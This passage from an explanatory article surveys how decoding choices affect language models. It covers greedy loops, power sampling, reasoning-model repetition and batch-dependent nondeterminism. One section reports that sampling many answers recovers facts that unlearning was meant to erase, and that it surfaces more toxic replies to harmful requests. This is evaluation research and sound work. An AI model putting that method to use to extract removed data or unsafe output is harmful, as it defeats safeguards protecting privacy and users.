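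The size of the effect is less certain. The greedy agent lost 24 runs to timeouts, and allowing for them reduces its disadvantage from a factor of 2.77 to 2.65. On a separate set of 100 tasks, sampling tripled the share of tasks with an answer but left recall almost unchanged, so the loss of recall may depend on the tasks. Telling the greedy agent to answer when it ran out of turns might also have narrowed the gap.

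After 50 steps of reinforcement learning failed to improve their agent, NS and colleagues abandoned the training and changed the temperature instead. The model had learned to find files, but much of what it could do did not show up under greedy decoding.

### Fifty rounds of paraphrasing

Greedy decoding can also get stuck across separate requests. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four instruction-tuned models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, and so on for 50 rounds, seeing only the latest version each time. The 450 starting sentences came from books, film scripts and BBC news.

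With greedy decoding, the text usually settled after a few rounds into one fixed sentence or a short cycle. Given "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B kept alternating between "start" and "begin". Llama-3.1-8B switched between a story that "commences" with a prologue and a narrative that "begins" with one.

If sentences have a maximum length, there are only finitely many, so one must eventually recur. Greedy decoding gives each sentence exactly one paraphrase, so once a sentence recurs, everything after it repeats too. The experiment shows how soon this happens.

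Sampling at T = 0.7 with top-p at 0.9 produced many more versions. GPT-4o-mini wrote an average of 24 to 31 different sentences in 50 rounds, depending on the type of text. In a longer run of 500 rounds, at least 66% of the chains still produced new sentences in the last 50. But new sentences became less frequent. Chains from film scripts averaged 24 different sentences after 50 rounds and 104 after 500, so the rate fell from about one new sentence every two rounds to one every five or six.

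Changing the prompt between rounds and alternating between two models each added variety, although some sentences still came back. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly, but individual sentences often reappeared.

### When the samples are nearly alike

Voting and resampling help only if the samples differ in whether they are right. A standard measure is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each question, while a second always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Both score 50% with one sample. With ten samples, the first model's pass@10 is 99.9%, while the second's is still 50%, and voting would not help it either.

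Post-training appears to push models towards the second pattern. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compares a Qwen base model for mathematics with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the trained version did far better with one sample, but its pass@k flattened as k grew. Its answers also clustered among those to which the base model assigned the highest probability. The paper also cites two other 2025 studies, led by Andre He and Yuda Song, in which base models overtook their post-trained versions when k was large.

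This fits the earlier evidence that post-training usually narrows a model's choices, although reinforcement learning alone seemed to preserve much of the variety. The narrowing also removed some correct solutions to hard problems.

Raising the temperature does not reliably help, because some models write nonsense at T = 1.3 and a low top-p setting can cancel much of the effect.

### Power sampling: sharpening whole answers

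Lowering the temperature favours probable tokens. Power sampling, the method that Karan and Du introduced, favours probable whole texts. It aims to draw each complete text x with a probability proportional to

p(x)^α

where p(x) is the model's probability for the whole text and α is a number above 1. At α = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and larger values favour the most probable texts more strongly.

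It may look as if sampling token by token at T = 1/α does the same thing, but it does not. For a candidate token t, the two methods use these weights:

- power sampling: Σ p(x)^α
- low temperature: (Σ p(x))^α

Both sums run over all complete texts that begin with the text so far followed by t. Power sampling raises each text's probability to the power α before adding. Low temperature adds the probabilities first and raises the total to α, so t gets the same weight whether that total comes from one very probable text or many improbable ones.

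In a small example adapted from theirs, token A leads to a single text with probability 0.40, and token B leads to three texts with probability 0.20 each. With α = 2, power sampling gives A a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.20² = 0.12. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent favors B instead, giving A 0.16 and B 0.60² = 0.36.

| Rule | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B |
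| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling at T = 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Sampling at T = 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |
| Power sampling, α = 2 | 57% | 43% |

As α grows, power sampling approaches an exact search for the most probable text, while sampling at T = 1/α approaches greedy decoding.

High-probability text can be a bad target. In the earlier example, where 100 wordings of "Yes" shared 70% of the probability and a single "No" answer had 30%, power sampling with α = 2 would produce "No" about 95% of the time, while a vote would select "Yes". The method therefore relies on correct solutions being individually probable. Karan and Du accept that the most probable text is not necessarily the best, and an intermediate value, α = 4, worked best in their tests.

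Nobody can compute p(x)^α for every possible text, so their algorithm approximates it by repeated rewriting. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the old and new versions by their value of p(x)^α, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each one. If the new version does better, it replaces the old one. If it does worse, it still replaces the old one some of the time, less often the worse it is.
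4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The table compares this with ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling and reinforcement learning on the MATH training problems. HumanEval is the set of short programming problems from the previous section.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
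| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Low temperature alone accounts for most of power sampling's gain over ordinary sampling, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500. Power sampling added another 3 to 15 points in every row. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing for Phi-3.5-mini, because reinforcement learning barely improved its mathematics score and lowered its programming score. On AlpacaEval, the set of open-ended requests, power sampling beat low temperature for both Qwen models and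 did slightly worse for Phi.

The samples also stayed varied. On MATH500, power sampling had a higher pass@k than the version trained with reinforcement learning for every k above 1, and at large k its pass@k matched the base model's.

For an answer of 679 tokens, the average on MATH500, the method requires the model to generate about 8.8 times as many tokens as it would in one ordinary pass. The multiplier grows with the length of the answer. By Karan and Du's formula, it would be about 130 for a 10,000-token chain of thought at the same settings.

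Later work has focused on reducing the computation required. *Scalable Power Sampling* replaces the rewriting with low-temperature sampling in which each token's weight also reflects how good its continuations are likely to be, and reports cutting delay by more than a factor of ten. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the rewriting on uncertain positions. A follow-up with the same main title as the original, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), likewise starts its rewrites at forks instead of random positions, and reports better results. Both changes make sense if different solutions separate at forks, because a rewrite that starts at a near-certain token mostly reproduces the same text.

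### What one greedy answer hides from an evaluator

Sampling can also reveal answers that a developer tried to remove. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular information, such as private data or copyrighted text, while keeping its other abilities. Evaluators have usually tested it by asking about the information and reading one greedy answer.

A test that uses greedy decoding detects a forbidden answer only if that answer is the model's greedy choice. If the answer has a probability of 5%, greedy decoding may never produce it, but 64 samples have a 96% chance of including it at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁴).

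In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but when Scholten and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, some were correct.

They reported an upper bound on the true leak rate. A standard formula calculates this bound, at a chosen confidence level, from the number of sampled answers and the number that leak the information. For 38% of the questions, the bound was above 10%. However, it is not a measured rate, and it can be high just because few answers were sampled. With no leaks at all, the bound at 99% confidence is 0.46% after 1,000 answers but 21% after 20.

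An average can also miss leaks. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, the greedy scores of two unlearning methods matched the average over sampled answers. But individual answers varied widely, and some revealed much more than the greedy one.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how the risk of a leak grows with repeated attempts. Their metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. When each answer either leaks or does not, this is the chance that at least one of the k leaks. The table gives results on TOFU for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, sampling from the full distribution at T = 1.

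| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, trained on the biographies | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| After unlearning with NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| After unlearning with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| Retrained without the biographies to be forgotten | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| After the researchers' own method, RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make a model forget. The fourth row weakens that conclusion, because a model that never saw the biographies still gave a matching answer to 62% of the questions within 128 attempts. It was presumably guessing, since a question such as an author's field of study has a limited number of plausible answers. With 128 attempts, NPO exceeds this baseline by about 12 points, and BLUR-NPO falls below it.

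The same thing happens in one of their news examples, about the new number of Polish bus route 666. The correct answer, 669, appeared among 64 samples from the unlearned models, but also among those from a model retrained without the article. Leaks are better evidence that a model remembers the information when they are more frequent than in a retrained model, or when the answer is too specific to guess. RULE, which repeatedly samples answers during training and adds the leaking ones to the material to be forgotten, scores far below the retrained model. It seems to make the model avoid the right answers more than if it had never learned them.

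On TOFU, leakage rose clearly with more attempts when top-p was 1, even at T = 0.2, but hardly rose when top-p was 0.2, even at T = 1. An evaluator who samples with a strict top-p may learn little more than from one greedy answer. By August 2026, at least one new benchmark, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), included plain sampling among its methods for recovering forgotten information.

Scholten and colleagues found a similar gap in safety tests. They gave three small models 100 harmful requests and sampled 1,024 answers to each request. On average, the sampled answers were consistently more toxic than the greedy answer. A service that always decoded greedily would not show those other answers to someone who repeated the same prompt, but rewording the request could still change which token ranks first.

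## Reasoning models on competition mathematics: why greedy decoding loops

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, so greedy decoding has many more chances to get stuck in a loop than it does in a short reply. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues measured how often this happens on competition problems, then trained small networks on an artificial task to find out why. A reader later spotted a fault in the small networks' training, so the team retrained them and published corrected results. The main conclusions held, and the fault did not affect the measurements on existing models.

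### Nine models and sixty problems

The researchers gave nine open reasoning models the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote 20 answers to every problem at each of six temperatures, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no penalty for repetition. An answer counted as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

This definition is strict to avoid counting ordinary repetition as looping. Loosening it to strings of 10 tokens appearing 10 times raised the measured looping rate of one model, QwQ-32B, from 4% to 49%. But nearly all the extra answers the researchers read were false alarms, such as a derivation that kept reusing the same expression.

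Most of the models had learned by distillation, in which a student model trains on text that a stronger teacher model wrote.

| Model | Teacher | Greedy answers that looped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker-3, 1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
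| OpenThinker-3, 7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini, then light reinforcement learning | 45% |

Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family, and looping fell as the temperature rose. Light reinforcement learning made almost no difference to looping in the Phi-4 models. On GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, the Qwen and OpenThinker families showed the same pattern.

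Most models looped more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues compared the five easiest and five hardest of the 15 problems in each exam, ranked by a model's accuracy at T = 0.8. At T = 0, OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped on 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The Phi-4 models looped more on problems they could solve, because they often reached a solution and then kept generating statements that they were about to present the answer.

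A student model that copied its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop only as often as the teacher. OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped on 30% of its answers and its teacher on 4%, so most of the student's looping must come from errors in what it learned. The same comparison is not possible for the distilled Qwen and Llama models because the nine models did not include their teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

### Two looping answers

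The researchers read some of OpenThinker-3 1.5B's greedy answers closely. One AIME problem splits the letters A to L at random into six pairs, writes each pair as a two-letter word in alphabetical order, and asks for the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then explained how a word is formed and repeated that explanation until the text ended. It never reached the useful observation that the last word can contain G only if no pair consists of two letters after G.

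Pipis and colleagues cut this answer off just before the final loop and had both the student and the teacher continue it. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, but none of the teacher's did. The teacher's five runs produced two different texts, presumably because of rounding differences, and one of them reached the right answer.

They also sampled 50 continuations from each model and had GPT-5 judge which ones contained a useful insight. At T = 0.7, 1 of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At T = 1, the counts were 8 and 32. Sampling helped the student escape the loop more than it helped it find the solution.

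Another problem asks how many arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 are divisible by 22. Divisibility by 11 requires the four digits in odd positions to add to 18, and the four in even positions to do the same. The model chose the last digit, which is in an even position, and then required the other three even positions to add to 18 without it. That would make the last digit 0, which is not available. The model wrote that this was a contradiction, started the derivation again, and made the same mistake about five more times.

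Unlike in the loop about the letters, the model kept moving forward in its reasoning but made the same mistake each time. When continuations were sampled at T = 0.7, the student corrected the mistake in 19 of 50 and the teacher in all 50.

The student's greedy answer eventually escaped, but then got stuck listing sets of three digits that add up to 17, even though it had already found all three. When the teacher took over at this point, all of its greedy continuations looped too. The researchers suggest that the confused text the teacher had to continue may have contributed, along with errors from its own training.

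### An easy step back against a hard step forward

To study loops like the one about the letters, Pipis and colleagues trained networks to find a route on a star graph. This is like a map where one road leads from a starting point to a hub, and several roads lead from the hub to different destinations. The network receives the starting point, the destination and a shuffled list of road segments, and writes out a route one point at a time.

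Every point except the hub has only one road onward. At the hub, the network has to piece together several segments from the shuffled list to work out which road ends at the destination. Earlier research found that networks trained to predict the next token fail to learn how to make this choice.

The training routes imitated a chain of thought that sometimes starts over. At each point, the route moved one step towards the destination with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. A perfect learner using greedy decoding would always take the 0.7 step and go straight to the destination.

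A network that cannot tell the roads apart has to spread its probability over them. Write p for the share of steps that go back, n for the number of roads that look alike, q₀ for the probability the network gives to going back, and qᵢ for the probability it gives to road i. Training minimises the average loss

−p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σᵢ ln qᵢ

The probabilities must add up to 1, and the loss is lowest when each one equals the weight in front of its logarithm:

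q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

If the probability of going back is p = 0.3 and the n = 5 roads forward are equally likely, each road has a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. The network assigns 70% of its probability to moving on, but greedy decoding picks the single most likely token, so it goes back every time. Three equally likely roads would be enough, because (1 − p)/n falls below p when n is greater than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

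In the earlier example, 100 wordings of "Yes" shared a first token, so greedy decoding used their combined probability. The five roads begin with different tokens, so their probabilities stay separate. In a proof, the roads would be possible next steps, and going back would be restating a known fact.

The same probabilities show how temperature helps:

| Temperature | Chance of taking one of the five roads | Average visits to the hub before doing so |
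| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | never leaves |
| 0.2 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.4 | 43% | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 58% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 70% | 1.4 |

By this arithmetic, a route at T = 0.2 would go back from the hub about nine times. The trained 85-million-parameter network went back 6.2 times on average, so the simple account is roughly right.

With greedy decoding, the network reached the destination only 5.48% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing a road at random. Sampling raised accuracy only to about 20%. The training routes never took a wrong road, so the network learned to take the same road again after every restart.

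The researchers then added some exploration to the training data. At the hub, the new routes took the correct road with probability 0.5, one of the other roads with probability 0.2, and went back with probability 0.3. Accuracy was still close to zero with greedy decoding but rose to 72.25% at T = 1.

Two further tests match the results from real models. When the roads were shorter, the network learned which one to take and greedy decoding stopped looping, just as real models loop less on easier problems. Making the network smaller brought the loops back. On the short roads, a 12-layer network never returned from the hub to the start, while a two-layer network did so about 10 times per route and a one-layer network about 53 times.

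This may also explain why many instruction-tuned models loop less than reasoning models. Reasoning models train on text full of restating, checking and starting over, so they can always easily return to an earlier step.

### Wrong turns that repeat

The loop in the divisibility problem needs a different explanation, because the model was not avoiding the next step. Pipis and colleagues changed the routes so that no choice was hard to learn. From the hub, each route followed one of the five roads, chosen at random, to its end. If that road led to the wrong destination, the route went back to the start for another attempt.

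A perfect learner would give each road a probability of 0.2, while the trained network gave probabilities of around 0.15 to 0.25. The network's most probable road stayed the same in 80% of pairs of consecutive visits, compared with about 20% if the errors had changed at random. With random errors, greedy decoding would have tried different roads and soon found the right one.

The second-ranked road also stayed the same in 60% of pairs. Greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked road, so the network's errors persisted, and it was not simply repeating what it had already written.

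Greedy accuracy was 44.43%, and the most visited road in each route was visited nearly 12 times on average. At every positive temperature tested, accuracy was about 99% and the most visited road was visited about twice. Even a low temperature works here because the roads' probabilities are so close. At T = 0.2, a road with a probability of 0.25 is only about three times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.2, so the model still sometimes takes the other roads.

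A small change in the training data removed the loops. Whenever a training route returned to the hub, each road it had already tried became 0.1 less likely, and the untried roads shared that probability. After one failed attempt, the tried road had a probability of 0.1 and each of the other four had 0.225. That gap is large enough to outweigh the network's usual errors. Greedy accuracy rose to 100%, and the network never took the same road twice.

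Both kinds of error can occur together. In another version, the hub had ten roads, and the training routes took the correct one with probability 0.5 and four of the wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. The network had trouble identifying the correct road, but after a failed attempt it could identify the road it had just taken.

Its best possible estimate was then 0.125 for that road and (1 − 0.125)/9, or about 0.097, for each of the others, so greedy decoding would go back to the one road that had already failed. This may be why greedy accuracy was only 15.0%, compared with 79.8% at T = 1. In the divisibility problem, the student similarly kept returning to a mistake that its teacher corrected every time.

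### Why temperature is only a partial fix

Raising the temperature makes less likely steps more likely, but it does not improve the network's estimate of which step is right. In the task with the hard choice at the hub and some exploration, the trained network's routes averaged 67.4 steps at T = 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. If the network gave each road a probability of exactly 0.14, it would take the correct one on about one visit in seven, compared with one in two for the perfect learner.

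Temperature was enough when the errors were small. In the task where the network's preferences merely persisted, its routes at T = 1 averaged 29.56 steps, almost the same as the 29.92-step average of its training routes.

Real models seem to fall between these cases. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker students mostly stopped looping but still wrote much longer chains of thought than QwQ-32B. A longer chain can also result from more checking, so length is a less exact measure of error here than on the star graph.

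Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap for this reason and suggest fixing the errors in training, for example by adding short hints to the teacher's text at points the student finds hard to predict. They have not tested this on a real model. Users of a finished model cannot change its training, so temperature is still their most practical remedy. It works best early, because repetition makes a model more confident in repeating itself, as it did with GPT-2.

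### How much accuracy greedy decoding costs

Two papers from late 2026 compare greedy decoding with sampling at T = 0.6 on the same pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models. One is a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the other is Qwen2.5-Math, a base model trained on mathematical text. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, by Jiang, Bao and colleagues, is mainly about choosing training problems. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) studies what reinforcement learning improves.

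| Model | Test | Greedy | Sampled at T = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distilled R1 | Average of six benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues | 38.7% | 53.6% |
| Distilled R1 | 300 MATH problems, Fan | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Average of six benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues | 22.8% | 19.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 300 MATH problems, Fan | 12.7% | 31.5% |

Both papers found that greedy decoding lowered the distilled model's accuracy by more than ten points. Further reinforcement learning did not close the gap. The versions that lost 12 to 18 points, mentioned earlier, were trained by Jiang and colleagues on small sets of problems chosen in several ways. A version trained on all 1,389 problems lost 10.5 points.

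These gaps are probably somewhat too large. The distilled model could write up to 32,768 tokens when sampling but only 12,288 with greedy decoding, so the lower limit also cut off some long answers that were not looping.

Fan provides more direct evidence that unfinished answers are the main problem. Of the distilled model's greedy failures, 92% reached the length limit. Fan stopped these answers at different earlier points and forced the model to give a final answer. In 54.8% of cases, stopping at at least one of those points produced the correct answer. Users could not expect to gain this much, because they would not know where to stop, but the result shows that the model had often done enough work to answer. The file-finding agent failed similarly, continuing to search instead of giving its list.

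The results for Qwen2.5-Math look contradictory, since greedy decoding was slightly ahead of sampling in one paper and far behind in the other. On MATH, the papers differ mainly in their greedy scores. With sampling, the model scored 33.5% on the problems that Jiang and colleagues used and 31.5% on Fan's. With greedy decoding, it scored 40.6% and 12.7%, respectively.

The prompt is the most likely reason. Fan found that 63% of the model's greedy answers fell into loops, often because it began by repeating the problem. Jiang and colleagues told the model to reason first and then box its answer, and only 21% of its greedy answers to their training problems ended in a verbatim loop. Greedy decoding follows a single path, so a prompt that changes the first few tokens can change the whole score. Sampling averages over many openings, so it depends less on any one of them.

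Reinforcement learning removed most of this problem. After 25 steps, Fan's greedy score on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 9.4% to 63.4%. A version that adjusted only about 40 tokens at forks per step did just as well, at 63.6%. In 38% of the answers this version corrected, the first change came in the opening tenth of the text, and most of these changes stopped the model from repeating the math problem. With greedy decoding, the versions of Qwen2.5-Math that Jiang and colleagues trained all scored within 1.7 points of their sampled averages. Jiang and colleagues measured this small gap after reinforcement learning, whereas Fan measured the large one before it.

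It is less clear why training helped this model so much more than the distilled one, but answer length may be one reason. On the same 1,389 problems, the distilled model's greedy answers averaged about 7,200 tokens and Qwen2.5-Math's about 1,200, so the distilled model had far more opportunities to enter a loop.

Greedy decoding also made the distilled model's scores less reliable. Jiang and colleagues trained each version several times with different random seeds. With greedy decoding, the standard deviation between runs reached 18.9 points on single benchmarks and 9.6 points on the six-benchmark average, compared with at most 1.7 points on the average when sampling. This is partly because they scored one greedy answer per problem but averaged the scores of four sampled answers.

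An ordinary instruction-tuned model shows the opposite pattern. Fan gave the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct 150 steps of reinforcement learning and tested it on five benchmarks. Sampled at T = 0.6, the trained model scored within 1.4 points of the original model with greedy decoding, so greedy decoding alone gave the original model most of the benefit of the training.

### What the developers recommend

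Developers of open reasoning models warn users about this problem. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for its R1 models, ideally 0.6, to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". Lower temperatures make loops more likely, while higher ones make sampling pick unlikely tokens more often.

The model card for Qwen's QwQ-32B recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 instead of greedy decoding, and suggests sampling from only the 20 to 40 most probable tokens. QwQ-32B looped on 4% of its greedy AIME answers, the lowest rate of the nine models, but a looping answer can use up the whole token limit without reaching a result.

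Qwen3 models can reason at length or answer directly, and the Qwen documentation gives separate settings for each mode. With reasoning on, it recommends T = 0.6, top-p = 0.95 and top-k = 20, and warns in capital letters against greedy decoding, which can reduce performance and cause endless repetition. With reasoning off, it suggests T = 0.7 and top-p = 0.8, without the warning. The model card for Qwen3-8B, the model used to measure how rare forks are across a million tokens, repeats the warning for reasoning mode.

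More recent advice favours even higher temperatures. According to Together AI, which hosts models for other developers, DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 1 and no top-p truncation for its later V4 Pro model. Its guide warns that lower temperatures can make the reasoning collapse and worsen the answers. Arthur notes that recommended temperatures for reasoning models usually lie between 0.6 and 1.

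Sampling does not always prevent excessively long reasoning. In a 2026 forum post titled *Qwen 3.8 get stuck in massive 20k–50k token thinking loops on SGLang?*, a user of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 reported waiting 45 to 80 minutes while the model wrote 20,000 to 55,000 tokens of reasoning before producing any code. The user had tried changing the temperature, among other remedies. The post describes one person's experience with one setup and does not establish whether the model was repeating itself or only taking a very long time to reach an answer.

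## One prompt answered a thousand times at temperature 0

Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt only if the arithmetic comes out the same every time, and on a shared server it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test that sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large instruction-tuned model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The test produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

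All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those eight answers account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so at least 72 versions continued with Queens and diverged later. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so the differences must have come from the calculation of the logits.

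### Why the order of additions changes the sum

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. A machine that keeps three significant digits, for example, would add 23.4 to 1,230 and round the sum, 1,253.4, to 1,250. The machine rounds after every addition, so the result can depend on how the additions are grouped. Even in ordinary Python, which keeps about 16 digits, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

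The errors are usually far smaller than that. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and added them up in each order. They got 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single logit, and many more in the layers before it. It usually does this in a 16-bit format such as BF16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits, or two to three decimal digits. The result can therefore change if the graphics processor (GPU) adds the same products in a different order.

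### Random threads and changing batches

A common explanation is that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once and adds their results in whatever order they finish. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, attributes the changing order to thread scheduling. This can happen when, say, 100 cores each add a number to one shared total. The order depends on which core gets there first, so two identical runs can give different totals.

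But Thinking Machines Lab points out that calculating the next token normally involves no additions of this kind. Software avoids them by giving each core a complete sum to compute, or by combining the partial sums in a fixed order. The researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit.

Outputs can vary even when the processor handles only one request at a time. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B this way on an NVIDIA H100. With the default attention routine, four runs of the same prompt produced two or three different texts, depending on the setup. Switching that routine off made all the runs identical. *BlockLock* does not identify what varied inside the routine, so random thread order remains a possible cause.

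The main cause is variation in the size of the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums. When it is small, the software splits each sum among several cores to keep them all busy, then adds the parts at the end. The order of additions for a request therefore depends on how busy the server is.

Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed, although mathematically the other rows should not affect it. Repeating the test gave exactly the same difference, so the difference was not random.

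If a server received the same requests in the same batches, it would normally return identical answers. A single user can't arrange that, because the batch depends on what other users are asking at that moment. Servers that run on CPUs have the same problem.

The number of tokens in a batch also helps determine which of several routines a serving program uses for the same calculation, as Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detent*. These routines can round the same sum differently. The way a server divides up a request can affect rounding too. Processing 100 tokens together and then 50 one at a time groups the numbers differently than processing all 150 together.

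Xin and colleagues measured the effect of load by running the 1,319 GSM8K school mathematics problems with greedy decoding at three loads: 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. With SGLang, a widely used serving program, the text of Qwen3-30B's answers changed between loads on 790 problems, and the final answer changed on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16. Overall scores stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% for Qwen and between 94.6% and 94.9% for Llama. Load therefore has little effect on average accuracy over many questions, but it can change whether a particular user gets the right answer.

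### How a rounding error becomes a different word

A rounding error changes greedy output only if it reverses the order of the two leading tokens. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions in text from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. A gap of 4 makes the leading token about 55 times as probable as the runner-up, so an error in the second decimal place does not change which token is chosen.

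But about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 had a gap below 0.001. Moving a model to another type of GPU typically changed the gap by 0.063, enough to reverse some of these near-ties.

This gives a rough formula for how often texts diverge. A change reverses the order only if it is larger than the gap and favours the runner-up, which it does half the time. The chance of a reversal at one token is therefore

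p = ½ × P(gap < size of the change)

and the chance that a text of L tokens diverges somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)^L. If 1% of gaps are below 0.1, and proportionally fewer are below smaller values, then about 0.63% are below 0.063 and p is about 0.3%. An answer of 300 tokens would diverge about 61% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens about 96% of the time. Predictions that Cooper and colleagues made in this way were typically about one and a half times the measured rates, which is close for such a simple model.

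BF16 makes near-ties more frequent because it is coarse. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so two logits of about 24 that differ by less than that may round to the same number. Qi and colleagues traced one divergence to the 280th generated token, where a logit had moved from 24.625 to 24.5. This change, the smallest BF16 allows at that size, swapped the top two tokens. In Cooper and colleagues' BF16 runs, the median gap at the first differing token was also 0.125.

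*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* shows the same pattern when a model switches between BF16 and FP16, the other common 16-bit format. On 30 of the 59 GSM8K problems where TinyLlama's output changed, the top two tokens were tied in BF16 at the critical position. On the problems where the output stayed the same, the median gap between the top two tokens was 5.9. Rounding errors built up inside the network to a similar extent in both groups, so the gap decided whether the text changed.

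In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup, but in another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A reversal like this affects the rest of the answer because each chosen token becomes part of the input, so the next probabilities can differ by far more than any rounding error. The answers may still agree in substance, but nothing forces their wording to match again.

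Greedy decoding's results vary more across hardware and batch sizes when a model reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding in 12 setups that combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the setups, equivalent to nearly three problems. The length of its answers also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per problem. For two instruction-tuned models of similar size, the standard deviations were under 2 points for score and at most 211 tokens for answer length.

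Outputs can differ in text and still give the same result. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote the HumanEval programs in BF16 and again in FP16, only 26.2% of the texts were identical, but 97.6% of the pairs either both passed or both failed the tests. Results changed more often on the GSM8K math problems, where the same change of format turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on 19% of the problems.

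### Taking the batch out of the calculation

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is batch invariance, which means that a request's numerical results do not depend on the other requests in its batch. This requires adding numbers in the same order at every batch size. Operations that treat each number separately are already batch-invariant, so only the three operations that add up many numbers need changes.

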